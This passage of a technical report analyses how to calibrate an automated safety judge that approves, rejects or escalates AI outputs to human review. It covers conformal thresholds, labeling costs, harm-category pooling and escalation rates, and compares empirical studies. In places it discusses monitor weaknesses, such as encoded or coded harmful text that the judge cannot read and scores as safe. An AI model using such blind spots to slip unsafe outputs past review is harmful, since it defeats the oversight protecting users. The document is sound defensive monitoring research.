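The stricter rule needs a lower approval threshold to provide its higher confidence, and the difference between the rules shrinks as the sample grows. With 59 unsafe calibration examples, the stricter rule approves 1.7% of unsafe cases on average, so that the rate stays under 5% for nearly every calibration sample.

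Choosing a threshold so that the observed rate of the serious error is at most 5% does not reliably keep the true rate below 5%. Tong and colleagues tested this approach on 1,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 points each, drawn from two overlapping normal distributions. Only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true error rate below 5%, and five-fold cross-validation did no better. The umbrella algorithm kept the true rate below 5% with at least 95% probability. The ordinary conformal rule also often exceeds the limit. With 100 unsafe examples, 44% of calibrations give a false approval rate above 5%.

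Luo and colleagues say the high-confidence guarantee needs many more examples than conformal prediction, with the number proportional to 1/ε² rather than 1/ε for an error level ε. Their comparison relies on Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound that is loose when errors are rare. Vovk's simplest result uses the same inequality and would require about 600 unsafe examples at 5% and 15,000 at 1%. The exact binomial calculation needs only 59 and 299, about three times the minimum for the ordinary rule. A team that can collect 19 unsafe examples for the 5% level therefore has good reason to collect 59.

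The proof of the stronger guarantee requires unsafe examples to be independent draws from one distribution, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability. The guarantee applies to split conformal prediction, which uses a separate calibration set. According to *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022), no comparable finite-sample result was known at the time for other distribution-free methods. Feldman and colleagues avoid holding out data, but their guarantee holds only on average over the examples collected.

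### How many outputs a team has to label

At prevalence π, a random sample needs about n/π outputs to include n unsafe ones. The table applies this to the smallest usable samples.

| Bound on false approvals | Unsafe examples | Labels at 5% prevalence | Labels at 1% | Labels at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% on average | 19 | 380 | 1,900 | 19,000 |
| 5% with 95% confidence | 59 | 1,180 | 5,900 | 59,000 |
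| 1% on average | 99 | 1,980 | 9,900 | 99,000 |
| 1% with 95% confidence | 299 | 5,980 | 29,900 | 299,000 |

These are expected numbers, and a random sample may contain fewer unsafe outputs. To have a 95% chance of finding at least 59 unsafe outputs at 1% prevalence, a team needs about 7,200 labels instead of 5,900. If each label takes two minutes, that is 240 hours of work. Nearly all of that time is spent labeling safe outputs, so t_S will be well calibrated long before t_U is usable.

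The table also leaves out the unsafe examples that the team needs for other purposes. Tong and colleagues use half of the examples of the serious class to train the classifier and half to set the threshold. One of their datasets records the onset of state-led mass killings, with 60 cases in 6,365 observations (just under 1%). Halving them leaves 30 for the threshold, and by the formula above, 30 examples can't support a bound below 9.5% with 95% confidence. A team that buys an existing judge, or trains one on public data, can use all its own examples for calibration. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) confirms that the minimum applies only to held-out examples of the serious class, not to training data.

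The minimum number of unsafe examples may still be too small in practice. Vovk advises against categories with fewer than about 100 examples, and Ding and colleagues recommend separate thresholds without reservation only when the rarest class has about that many. Writing synthetic unsafe outputs or oversampling suspicious ones would take less effort than random sampling, but these examples may not be exchangeable with the unsafe outputs the judge receives in use.

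### Pooling harm categories

"Unsafe" usually covers several kinds of harm, such as fraud, self-harm and weapons, and α_U limits only the average approval rate across them. If weapons advice makes up 10% of unsafe outputs, a 5% bound allows the system to approve up to half of it. Marginal coverage has the same weakness, because it averages over the safe and unsafe classes.

A separate threshold for each category would remove the problem, but each category then needs its own 19 examples at 5%. Nobody knows the category of a new output in advance, so the system can approve it only after ruling out every kind of harm. With a single unsafe score, the output has to score below the lowest category threshold, so one category with too few examples would block all approvals. A team that wants to be 95% sure that all five thresholds in a five-category system are good needs more examples. It could allow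 a 1% chance of failure for each threshold, which takes 90 examples per category and 450 in total.

Pooling similar categories reduces these numbers. Suppose a team has 12 examples in each of five categories. None has enough for a 5% bound, but the 60 together are enough even for the version with 95% confidence. Clustered conformal prediction, which Ding and colleagues developed for problems with hundreds of classes, chooses the groups from data:

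1. Set aside part of the calibration set for clustering.
2. Describe each class by several quantiles of its nonconformity scores, including the one at 1 − α.
3. Group classes with similar quantiles, using a standard clustering algorithm called k-means.
4. Compute one threshold per group from the rest of the calibration set.

Ding and colleagues compared the methods on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with a 90% coverage target. With an average of 20 calibration examples per class, coverage of a typical class was 5.2 points away from the target under marginal calibration, 5.4 under separate thresholds and 3.9 under clustering. The prediction sets averaged 23 labels with separate thresholds and 2.7 with clustering. With 75 examples per class, separate thresholds matched clustering on coverage, at 2.8 points, but still produced larger sets. This measure counts coverage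 above the target as an error, just like coverage below it. A safety team would care mainly about shortfalls, but Ding and colleagues report a similar pattern for the share of classes with coverage at least 10 points too low.

Pooling categories weakens the guarantee, which then holds for each group as a whole. It holds for every category in a group only if their scores have the same distribution. Otherwise, Ding and colleagues show that a category's coverage can fall short by up to ε, the largest vertical gap between the cumulative score distributions of any two categories in the group. If α_U and ε are both 5%, the bound on false approvals for a single category rises from 5% to 10%.

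A team can't establish from a small sample that ε is small. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, 20 examples determine a cumulative distribution only to within about 30 percentage points with 95% confidence. Pooling is most useful for categories with so few examples that the team can't check whether they belong together. The team then has to rely on its understanding of the harms and the judge, for example by asking whether coded language about drugs is as hard for the judge to recognise as coded language about weapons.

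*Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control* (Combes, Coeurjolly and Dervillé, 2026) introduces a different way of pooling, built for labelling regions of images. The method controls a weighted average of the groups' error rates, so a team can give rare groups as much weight as common ones. With five equally weighted harm categories and an average limit of 5%, the false approval rate for any one category could reach 25%. That is lower than the 50% possible for weapons advice under ordinary pooling, but the method still doesn't guarantee a rate of 5% or less for each category.

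In the example with 12 unsafe examples per category, the clustering algorithm would not group the five categories, because each has too few examples to estimate the 95% quantile. It puts such classes in a "null" cluster, which uses the marginal threshold computed from all classes together. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) points out that the same happens to classes with no calibration examples, whereas fully separate calibration gives them an infinite threshold. For a safety judge, falling back on the marginal threshold means using the one that approved a third of unsafe outputs in the earlier example. An infinite threshold sends everything to review, which creates a lot of work for reviewers but shows the team that it needs more examples.

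## How much more human review should an unsafe-class target require?

Lowering t_U stops unsafe outputs from reaching users, but it also sends many safe outputs to reviewers. The number depends on how well the judge separates the two classes, how small α_U is, and how many safe outputs the team lets the system reject without review. A team that knows its judge's score distributions can calculate the escalation rate in advance.

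### The escalation rate on a ROC curve

At a cut-off t, the judge flags an output as unsafe if its score is at least t. The true positive rate, TPR(t), is the share of truly unsafe outputs it flags, and the false positive rate, FPR(t), is the share of truly safe outputs it flags. Plotting TPR against FPR as t moves from the highest score to the lowest gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A judge that guesses at random produces a diagonal line, and a better judge's curve bends towards the top left corner.

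When t_U is below t_S, the system escalates every output that scores between them. Among safe outputs, that is the share above t_U minus the share above t_S, and the same holds for unsafe outputs. With prevalence π, this gives

escalation rate = (1 − π) × [FPR(t_U) − FPR(t_S)] + π × [TPR(t_U) − TPR(t_S)].

Calibration sets two of these four rates, TPR(t_U) at 1 − α_U and FPR(t_S) at α_S. The other two come from the ROC curve. FPR(t_U) is the false positive rate at which the curve reaches a height of 1 − α_U, and TPR(t_S) is the curve's height at a false positive rate of α_S.

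In the running example of 10,000 outputs, 5% are unsafe and the average unsafe score is 2.5 standard deviations above the average safe score. With both error levels at 5%, t_U = 0.855 and t_S = 1.645, so FPR(t_U) is 19.6% and TPR(t_S) is 80.4%. The escalation rate is 0.95 × (19.6% − 5%) + 0.05 × (95% − 80.4%) = 14.6%, or 1,462 outputs, of which 1,389 are safe. When unsafe outputs are rare, the escalation rate is therefore roughly the false positive rate at the required true positive rate, minus α_S.

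The two brackets are equal in this example because the score distributions have the same width and the error levels match. The escalation rate would therefore be 14.6% at any prevalence, and the review queue would contain the same proportion of unsafe outputs as the original traffic. At 5% prevalence, reviewers would find one unsafe output in every 20 they read. The much smaller queue of empty sets under marginal calibration was 47% unsafe.

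Before this kind of calibration became common, researchers used ROC curves to design classifiers that can decline to answer. Pietraszek, in *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis*, chose the two cut-offs by minimising cost, by limiting the share of undecided cases, or by requiring a given improvement. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) limits the undecided share of each class separately, which amounts to capping each bracket in the formula. That approach suits a team with a fixed number of reviewers. A class-conditional target instead fixes the error rates, so the number of reviews depends on the judge.

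### A one-sided target leaves the review rate open

A target for the unsafe class alone fixes t_U and therefore which outputs the system may approve. At α_U = 5%, the system approves 7,661 outputs, of which 25 are unsafe. The target does not determine how to handle the other 2,339, of which 475 are unsafe and 1,864 are safe. The team can reject them all, review them all, or choose a t_S that splits them between rejection and review.

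| What happens above t_U = 0.855 | Rejection threshold t_S | Safe outputs rejected | Human reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject everything | 0.855 | 1,864 | 0 |
| Review as many outputs as marginal calibration did | 0.978 | 1,559 | 312 |
| Reject 5% of safe outputs | 1.645 | 475 | 1,462 |
| Review everything | none | 0 | 2,339 |

All four policies have the same false approval rate, but their escalation rates range from zero to 23.4%. Knowing that a judge misses at most 5% of unsafe outputs is therefore not enough to estimate staffing needs without its false rejection rate.

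Rejecting everything above t_U is ordinary Neyman-Pearson classification, with no undecided cases. Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, tested the umbrella algorithm of Tong and colleagues on simulated normal scores with a 10% limit on one error. When the class averages were 1.5 or 2 standard deviations apart, the other error exceeded 10% in all 5,000 repetitions. A team that cannot accept that many false rejections needs human review or a better judge.

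### Marginal and class-conditional calibration compared

The next table compares ways of setting the cut-offs for the same judge. The last column shows how many extra reviews each method needs per false approval avoided, compared with the first row.

| Calibration | Approve below | Reject above | False approvals | False rejections | Human reviews | Extra reviews per avoided false approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
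| Marginal, 95%, empty sets escalated | 2.05 | 2.80 | 164 | 24 | 312 (3.1%) | – |
| Class-conditional, 95% for both classes | 0.855 | 1.645 | 25 | 475 | 1,462 (14.6%) | 8 |
| Class-conditional, 95% for unsafe, false rejections held at 24 | 0.855 | 2.80 | 25 | 24 | 2,125 (21.2%) | 13 |
| Marginal, 99.75% | 0.855 | 4.00 | 25 | 0 | 2,306 (23.1%) | 14 |

At the same nominal level of 95%, class-conditional calibration needs almost five times as many reviews as marginal calibration. The extra 1,150 reviews per 10,000 outputs take about 38 hours at two minutes each and prevent 139 false approvals. That is about eight extra reviews for each false approval prevented, which seems worthwhile if the harm is serious.

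However, this comparison leaves out the false rejections, which rise from 24 to 475. The system now rejects 877 outputs automatically, and more than half of them are safe. An output that scores exactly at the rejection threshold of 1.645 has only a 12% chance of being unsafe. The 5% error level applies to both classes, but there are 19 safe outputs for every unsafe one, so 5% of the safe class is nearly as large as the whole unsafe class.

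The third row removes this effect by keeping false rejections at 24, which corresponds to an α_S of about 0.25%. Escalation rises to 21.2%, and each avoided false approval requires 13 extra reviews. This is the fairest estimate of the review needed for the additional protection, because users lose no more safe outputs than before. The lower figure of eight depends on rejecting another 451 safe outputs that reviewers could have approved. An α_S of 0.25% requires about 400 safe calibration examples, which are easy to collect at 5% prevalence.

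The last row shows marginal calibration with its target coverage raised to about 99.75%, the level needed to cover 95% of unsafe outputs. This sends 23.1% of outputs to review.

Most of the 8.5-percentage-point reduction in review under class-conditional calibration comes from rejecting more safe outputs, so it would be misleading to call it a saving at equal protection. If the team keeps false rejections at 24, class-conditional calibration saves only 181 reviews. If the team sets α_S to about 0.003%, it produces the same thresholds as the 99.75% marginal rule and saves none. Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova make a similar point about their photograph system. With two labels, marginal calibration amounts to abstaining whenever the classifier's confidence is below a fixed level, and Mondrian calibration uses two separate thresholds.

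Unlike marginal calibration, class-conditional calibration lets a team choose the two error levels separately, without knowing the prevalence of unsafe outputs. If prevalence were 1%, the 99.75% marginal level would guarantee only that the sets miss at most 25% of unsafe outputs.

### The rising price of a stricter limit

Avoiding one false approval takes 13 reviews on average, but the number rises steeply as the team lowers t_U and sends more outputs to review. At each step, the number of reviews needed to catch one more unsafe output is 1 divided by the probability that an output with a score at t_U is unsafe. At 2.05, where marginal calibration stops approving, that probability is 28%, so catching one more unsafe output takes fewer than four reviews. At 0.855, the probability is only 1.9%, and it takes 52.

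The following table holds α_S at 5% and changes only α_U.

| α_U | Approval threshold t_U | False approvals | Human reviews | Extra reviews per further false approval avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.218 | 50 | 633 (6.3%) | – |
| 5% | 0.855 | 25 | 1,462 (14.6%) | 33 |
| 2% | 0.446 | 10 | 2,726 (27.3%) | 84 |
| 1% | 0.174 | 5 | 3,713 (37.1%) | 197 |
| 0.1% | −0.590 | 0.5 | 6,486 (64.9%) | 616 |

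Lowering the unsafe-class target from 5% to 1% sends another 2,251 outputs to people and stops 20 more unsafe ones, or about 113 reviews for each. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful the outputs are. A team might accept 113 reviews to stop one set of instructions for making a weapon, but not to stop one rude reply. Reviewer error reduces the benefit.

Each review stops fewer unsafe outputs on average when unsafe outputs are rarer. If only 1% of outputs were unsafe, using the 5% level for both classes would still send 1,462 of every 10,000 outputs to review, but reviewers would see about 15 unsafe outputs instead of 73.

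### How good the judge has to be

A more accurate judge reduces review much more than a small adjustment to α_U does. In the next table, the distance between the average safe and unsafe scores varies, while α_S and prevalence both stay at 5%. The table also gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe output scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one.

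| Distance between averages | AUC | Escalation at α_U = 5% | Escalation at α_U = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 85.6% | 51% | 74% |
| 2.0 | 92.1% | 31% | 57% |
| 2.5 | 96.1% | 15% | 37% |
| 3.0 | 98.3% | 4% | 19% |
| 3.5 | 99.3% | none needed | 7% |

At α_U = 1%, this judge escalates more than half of all outputs to human reviewers, even though its AUC of 92% would look respectable in most evaluations. Raising the distance from 2 to 3 cuts the escalation rate at the 5% level from 31% to 4%. For a team with heavy traffic, improving the judge may therefore cost less than hiring reviewers.

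AUC is still a poor guide to escalation, because the escalation needed to meet α_U depends on the lowest-scoring unsafe outputs, while AUC averages over all of them. Suppose the judge from the running example cannot recognise 6% of unsafe outputs, perhaps because they are in a code it can't decode, and scores them like ordinary safe outputs. Its AUC is 93.4%, higher than that of the judge with a distance of 2. To keep the false approval rate at 5%, however, t_U has to fall from 0.855 to about 0.30, which raises escalation from 15% to 33%. At α_U = 1%, escalation rises from 37% to 76%, compared with 57% for the judge with the lower AUC.

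If α_U is larger than the blind spot, the system can approve every unsafe output the judge fails to recognise and stay within its limit. If α_U is smaller, the system has to hold back some of these outputs. The judge cannot distinguish them from safe outputs, so the system also holds back a similar share of the safe ones. A team comparing judges should therefore look only at the false positive rate at its required true positive rate.

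### When empty sets replace ambiguous ones

If the judge is good enough for the chosen error levels, t_U rises above t_S and scores between them get empty sets. This happens when the ROC curve passes above the point with a false positive rate of α_S and a true positive rate of 1 − α_U. If the curve passes below that point, some sets are ambiguous, and if it passes through the point, every set has one label. If the two classes' scores are normally distributed with equal standard deviations and both error levels are 5%, the change from some ambiguous sets to some empty sets occurs when the means are 3.29 standard deviations apart. At α_U = 1% and α_S = 5%, it occurs at 3.97.

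Sadinle and colleagues give an equivalent test. A label stays in the set when its probability is above that label's threshold, so empty sets are possible only if the two thresholds add up to more than 100%. With class-conditional calibration at 5%, the thresholds are 1.9% for "unsafe" and 87.6% for "safe". They add up to 89.5%, so no sets are empty. With marginal calibration at 95%, both thresholds are 72%, for a total of 144%, so empty sets are possible.

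As a result, making the error levels stricter doesn't always increase review. If the system escalates empty sets and both error levels are 15%, people review 7.8% of outputs in the running example. Lowering both levels to 10.6% reduces the review rate to zero, but lowering them further to 5% raises it to 14.6%. Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova saw the same pattern in their photograph tests, where the rate of undecided cases fell as empty sets disappeared, then rose as ambiguous sets replaced them.

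The class-conditional error limits do not require anyone to review empty sets. For the judge with a distance of 3.5, the thresholds at the 5% level are t_S = 1.645 and t_U = 1.855. A single cut-off anywhere between them keeps both error rates at or below 5% with no reviews. The lower end is better for a safety judge because rejecting everything above 1.645 gives a false approval rate of 3.2% and rejects only 5% of safe outputs.

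### Why two thresholds are the best rule

*Classification with confidence* (Lei, 2014) studies, for two classes, whether a different method could meet the same limits with fewer reviews. For a safety judge, the task is to choose one region of outputs where "unsafe" stays in the set and another where "safe" stays. Each region must contain the required share of its own class, and together they must cover every possible output. The system escalates outputs that fall in both regions, so the aim is to make this overlap as improbable as possible.

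Wang and Qiao (2018) restate the solution in *Learning Confidence Sets using Support Vector Machines*. The best regions come from two cut-offs on the probability that an output is unsafe, each placed so that its own class just reaches the required coverage. They illustrate this with two overlapping normal curves, as in the running example.

The reason is easiest to see for approvals. Let f_U(x) and f_S(x) be the probability densities of an output x among unsafe and safe outputs. Approving outputs like x uses up the α_U allowance in proportion to f_U(x) and approves safe outputs in proportion to f_S(x). A judge therefore approves the most safe outputs by starting with the highest ratio f_S(x)/f_U(x) and working down until the allowance runs out. Any other rule with the same false approval rate would replace some outputs above the final ratio with others below it, so it would approve fewer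 safe outputs.

This is the Neyman-Pearson lemma from hypothesis testing. *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* (2011) describes the general version, which limits the chance of wrongly rejecting one hypothesis and finds the test most likely to reject it when the alternative is true. Here the hypothesis is "this output is unsafe", and approving the output means rejecting that hypothesis. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) proves a version for prediction sets by comparing the likelihood-ratio rule with any other rule that satisfies the same constraint. *Set-valued Classification with Confidence* (Lei, 2016) describes the prediction set as the labels that these tests fail to reject.

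The same argument with the classes swapped gives the best rule for automatic rejections. If t_U is below t_S, the approval and rejection regions do not overlap, so the system can use both rules at once. Together, they leave the smallest review queue that the two error limits allow. Prevalence affects the size of the queue but not which rule is best. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an output is unsafe rises with f_U(x)/f_S(x), so ranking outputs by either gives the same order.

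In the running example, this means no rule based on the judge's score can keep false approvals at 5% and approve more than 80.4% of safe outputs. The system has to send the other 1,864 safe outputs to human review or reject them. A different calibration method cannot change this, because the scores of safe and unsafe outputs overlap.

### What the optimality results minimise and assume

Sadinle and colleagues extended Lei's result to any number of classes, but they minimise the average number of labels in the set. With two labels, that average is

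1 + P(both labels) − P(neither label).

If no sets are empty, minimising the average set size also minimises the escalation rate. If some are empty, the two aims differ, because an empty set lowers the average but the output may still need human review. The theorem also shows that the same thresholds minimise both the number of safe outputs with "unsafe" in their sets and the number of unsafe outputs with "safe" in theirs.

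The two versions differ when the classes are well separated. Lei requires every output to have at least one label, and assigns an arbitrary class to outputs that would otherwise have none. Sadinle and colleagues object that this hides how well separated the classes are and may give ambiguous cases a definite label. For a safety judge, the choice of class is less arbitrary because a team will usually prefer to reject these outputs.

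Both results assume that the true probabilities are known. Sadinle and colleagues also assume that the probabilities vary continuously around the thresholds. A judge that gives grades from 1 to 5 breaks this assumption, because thousands of outputs can share the grade at the threshold. To use the whole allowance, the system would have to decide some of those cases at random. If it escalates all of them instead, it sends more cases to human review than the theory requires.

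A more important assumption is that higher scores always mean a higher probability of harm. If a judge gives its lowest scores to encoded text that it can't read, and much of that text is unsafe, the best rule would escalate the lowest scores as well as the middle ones. Class-conditional calibration with a single t_U would still keep the false approval rate within its limit, but only by lowering t_U for all inputs or by letting unsafe encoded text use up the false approvals that the limit allows.

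Sadinle and colleagues also show that when the probabilities are estimated, the estimated regions get closer to the best ones as the largest error in the probabilities falls and the sample grows. Adding split conformal calibration preserves this result.

Wang and Qiao argue that estimating probabilities can be harder than classifying, especially when each case has many features. They train a support vector machine, a standard classifier, to learn the two boundaries directly. Their theory assumes that the ambiguous band includes outputs with a 50% probability of being unsafe. In the running example, the band covers probabilities from 1.9% to 12.4%, so the assumption fails even though 14.6% of outputs are ambiguous. When unsafe outputs are rare, most cases that need review are ones an ordinary classifier would confidently call safe.

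Likelihood-ratio thresholds also remain optimal under a stricter definition of the error rate. Rava and Gang divide the errors in each class by the number of outputs in that class that received an automatic decision, because a system can otherwise keep its error rate low by deciding few outputs. In the running example, 25 of the 427 unsafe outputs with an automatic decision are false approvals, or 5.9%. Limiting this error rate to 5% in each class would raise the escalation rate from 14.6% to 18.3%. Their definition better measures the reliability of automatic decisions, but the share of all unsafe outputs that are falsely approved is more relevant for a team that wants to limit how many unsafe outputs skip review.

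### The extra reviews from a small calibration set

The rates so far assume that the team knows the thresholds exactly. To be 95% confident of meeting the limit, the team needs a lower t_U, which adds reviews. Suppose α_U is 5% and t_S is exactly 1.645 for the judge in the running example. With 59 unsafe examples, the average escalation rate is 37% instead of 14.6%, which is as high as α_U = 1% would require if the thresholds were known exactly. The average falls to about 22% with 300 unsafe examples and 18% with 1,000.

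Rava and Gang's simulations show a similar increase in undecided cases. They limited both error rates to 10% under their stricter definition, with 95% confidence that both limits held, and calibrated on 500 examples per class. At a distance of 2 standard deviations, their method left 42.2% of cases undecided on average, compared with 19.4% for a rule that knew the true distributions. At a distance of 3, the figures were 1.7% and zero.

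Collecting more labels can therefore reduce the total human work. When 5% of outputs are unsafe, going from 59 to 300 unsafe examples takes about 4,800 more labels and saves roughly 1,500 reviews per 10,000 outputs. If a label takes as long as a review, the time saved on reviews makes up for the extra labeling after about 33,000 outputs.

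## How much more review have experiments measured?

Three studies from 2026 ran marginal and class-conditional calibration on the same data, each with a 90% coverage target. None of them tested a language model as a safety judge. Instead, a rare class stands in for unsafe outputs, and undecided cases are sent to an expert or a laboratory, or photographed again. *ConformalGuard* (2026) uses language-model classifiers, but to limit false positives on phishing email, not to compare the two kinds of calibration.

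The largest experiment is in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, by Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal. They ran seven types of classifier on 15 public datasets, including loan defaults, card fraud and hospital readmissions. They repeated this with three settings for correcting the probabilities and ten random splits, for a total of 3,150 runs.

Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova added conformal prediction to BioGaze, an open-source program that checks passport photographs. For each of 14 criteria, such as open eyes or no sunglasses, a small classifier used BioGaze's outputs to estimate the probability of a violation. The photographs were synthetic, and no identity appeared in both the calibration and test data.

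Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov studied virtual screening, which predicts the properties of molecules before anyone tests them. They used random forests on four datasets, with ten random splits of each.

| Data | Share of rare class | Rare-class coverage, marginal | Rare-class coverage, class-conditional | Undecided, marginal | Undecided, class-conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 tabular datasets, average | 0.17% to 30% | 30.5% | 92.2% | 12.5% | 38.3% |
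| Passport photographs | about 7% | 82% | 90% | 7.4% | 10.4% |
| BACE (enzyme inhibition) | 46% | 89.4% | 89.3% | at least 23% | at least 23% |
| BBBP (entry to the brain) | 23% | 64.8% | 90.3% | at least 5% | at least 26% |
| Tox21 (toxicity test) | 16% | 38.9% | 89.4% | at least 12% | at least 49% |
| ClinTox (toxicity in trials) | 8% | 4.2% | 94.6% | at least 1% | at least 75% |

The molecular study reports average set sizes instead of review rates. On Tox21, the average rose from 1.12 labels to 1.49. A set can hold at most two labels, so at least 49% of the class-conditional sets must have contained both.

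### How far marginal coverage fell

Some cases are much worse than the averages. In sensor data from Scania trucks, 1.7% of records showed a failure in the air pressure system. With gradient-boosted trees, marginal calibration covered 0.8% of those failures and class-conditional calibration covered 89.8%. For credit-card defaults, which made up 22% of the cases, Singh and colleagues report coverage of 57.7% and 90.3%, respectively.

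In the passport study, marginal calibration was on target for overall coverage but covered only 37% of images with posterization, a fault that turns smooth colours into flat bands. With class-conditional calibration, average coverage over ten splits was between 89% and 92% for every criterion. Coverage varied much more on single splits, ranging from 76% to 100% across the criteria on one of them, partly because some criteria had few violations to test.

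Changing the model didn't fix the low coverage of the rare class. On BBBP, marginal conformal prediction covered 65% of the rare class with a random forest, 63% with a graph neural network and 72% with a language model pretrained on chemical notation. Changing the nonconformity score helped somewhat. Adaptive prediction sets, which add labels from most to least probable until their total probability reaches a threshold, covered 75% of the rare class on BBBP and an average of 56% on the 15 tabular datasets.

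Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov also looked at which rare-class compounds received only the wrong label. On the BBBP split they examined, these included nine of the 13 compounds built on a plain benzene ring and none of those with complex fused rings. Benzene rings are common in both classes, so a filter that escalates unusual inputs would probably have missed these errors. A safety judge could have the same weakness with harmful requests in ordinary language.

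### Why review rose so much more in some datasets

Across the four molecular datasets, marginal coverage falls and class-conditional review rises as the rare class gets rarer. BACE is nearly balanced, so one pooled threshold already suits both classes and separate thresholds change almost nothing. However, at least 23% of its prediction sets contain both labels under either method, so balance alone doesn't keep review low.

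The passport photographs are an exception to this pattern. Each image violates exactly one of the 14 criteria, so violations make up about 7% of the decisions, close to the 8% of toxic compounds in ClinTox, but the passport classifiers separated their two classes far better. Marginal calibration covered 82% of the violations and only 4% of the toxic compounds. Class-conditional calibration left 10% of the passport decisions undecided, compared with at least 75% in ClinTox.

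Modeling each class's scores as a normal curve, with equal widths, gives a rough measure of that separation. With both error levels at 10%, an escalation rate of 49%, as in Tox21, corresponds to average scores about 1.05 standard deviations apart, or an AUC of 77%. The judge in the running example has averages 2.5 standard deviations apart and would escalate only about 1% of outputs at those levels. Tightening both levels to 5% would raise the escalation rate to about 67% for Tox21 and 15% for the judge. The review rates in the three studies therefore apply to a fairly loose limit, which allows the system to approve up to one in ten unsafe outputs.

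The passport study tested separation directly by giving the classifiers less information:

| Information available to each classifier | Violation coverage | Sets with both labels |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 BioGaze decisions and 7 other measurements | 90% | 4% |
| BioGaze's decision on that criterion and the 7 measurements | 91% | 10% |
| The 7 measurements only | 94% | 55% |

Coverage held up with weak features, but more than half of the sets became useless for an automatic decision. The first row is probably optimistic. Because each synthetic photograph has only one violation, a classifier can use a warning about closed eyes to rule out sunglasses. Real photographs can have both faults. A safety judge may use a similar shortcut if each unsafe example in the test data contains only one type of harm.

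Small calibration samples also increase the amount of review. ClinTox has 112 toxic compounds, so a quarter of the data provides about 28 for calibration. At the 10% error level, rounding raises expected coverage from the 90% target to 27/29, or 93%. Some of the extra ambiguity therefore comes from this excess coverage, which would shrink with a larger sample.

### A disagreement about isotonic regression

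Correcting the judge's probabilities can also change the review rate. Singh and colleagues tested isotonic regression, which adjusts the scores with a step function that never decreases. They write that it reduced the average set size of random forests from 1.42 to 1.35 and lowered abstention by 6.8 percentage points, but their table shows set size rising from 1.22 to 1.40 and abstention rising from 26.2% to 41.3%.

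The table is more plausible. It also shows abstention rising from 34% to 46% for boosted trees and from 31% to 47% for logistic regression. Isotonic regression gives many cases the same score, and when the threshold equals that score, all of those cases keep the label. This raises both coverage and ambiguity, and coverage of the rare class did rise in all three model families. Platt scaling, which rescales scores smoothly, changed abstention by no more than two points. A team that wants fewer reviews therefore has reason to be wary of rounding its judge's scores or fitting a step function to them.

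### Higher coverage with nearly the same decisions

Class-conditional calibration raised the coverage of passport violations by eight points. The share of violations that the system passed as compliant fell by only one point, from 4.9% to 3.9%, which is about as large as the variation between splits.

Empty sets explain the difference. Marginal calibration missed 18% of violations, of which about 5 percentage points received the single label "compliant" and the other 13 received empty sets, which already led to a new photograph. Most of the gain in coverage therefore came from cases the system would not have accepted anyway.

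Zwart (2026) explains in *Conformal Tradeoffs* why coverage can't predict how much more review is needed. The target limits the total share of misses in a class, but the data determine how many are wrong single labels and how many are empty sets. Two cut-offs can also produce different coverage but lead to the same actions. In the running example, marginal calibration leaves the set empty between 2.05 and 2.80 and covers 38% of unsafe outputs. If the two thresholds were swapped, every set in that band would contain both labels, and coverage of unsafe outputs would rise to 67%. As long as people review both empty and two-label sets, the system would still approve the same 164 unsafe outputs and send the same 312 outputs to review.

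The extra review needed for each gain in protection depends heavily on how a team measures protection. Out of 10,000 passport decisions, about 714 concern real violations. Class-conditional calibration requires 300 more retakes, covers 57 more violations and passes only seven fewer. That is about five extra retakes for each additional violation covered, but about 42 for each false pass avoided. The second ratio is the one that matters for safety, but it is very uncertain because the difference in passes is so small.

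On BBBP, the gain in coverage did change the decisions. Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov report that marginal calibration gave 84% of rare-class compounds a single label, and 58.4% of those labels were right. About 35% of the rare class therefore received only the wrong label, the equivalent of a false approval. Class-conditional calibration gave 87% a single label, and 88.8% of those labels were right, so the share that received only the wrong label fell to about 10%. Almost all the misses under marginal calibration were wrong single labels, so the 25-point rise in coverage lowered the false-approval rate by nearly as many points.

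The tabular study doesn't report enough to calculate false approvals. Its average set size and abstention rate imply that about 8% of marginal sets contained both labels and 4% were empty, compared with about 37% and 1% under class-conditional calibration. Nearly all of the extra review therefore came from sets containing both labels, but the averages don't show how many of the empty marginal sets belonged to the rare class.

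### Comparisons at equal protection

All the increases in review so far come from comparing the two methods at the same nominal level of 90%. They show what happens when a team changes methods but keeps its target, which also changes its level of protection. Measuring how much review the method itself adds requires keeping both error rates the same across the two methods. *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (2026) poses the problem this way, as Lei did, by fixing limits on both errors and minimizing the ambiguous region.

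None of the three studies raised the marginal target until it gave the same protection as class-conditional calibration. The passport study came closest, because it also tested rules with cut-offs tuned to a chosen abstention rate.

| Rule | Violations passed | Compliant decisions flagged as violations | Retakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal calibration | 4.9% | 3.5% | 7.4% |
| Class-conditional calibration | 3.9% | 3.9% | 10.4% |
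| One tuned confidence cut-off | 3.9% | 2.7% | 9.6% |
| Two tuned cut-offs | 4.8% | 1.5% | 7.3% |
| Randomised adaptive prediction sets | 3.8% | 2.6% | 7.2% |

With two labels, marginal calibration is a single confidence cut-off, so the third row approximates marginal calibration at another level. That cut-off passes the same share of violations as class-conditional calibration, with slightly fewer retakes and fewer false flags. On this dataset, the three-point increase in retakes therefore disappears when the methods being compared pass the same share of violations.

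The differences are too small to rank the rules reliably, because the retake rate for class-conditional calibration varied by 2.8 points between splits. Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova recommend class-conditional calibration when an authority needs to state a limit on missed violations in advance. A tuned rule may do as well in a test, but its miss rate is a by-product of the tuning.

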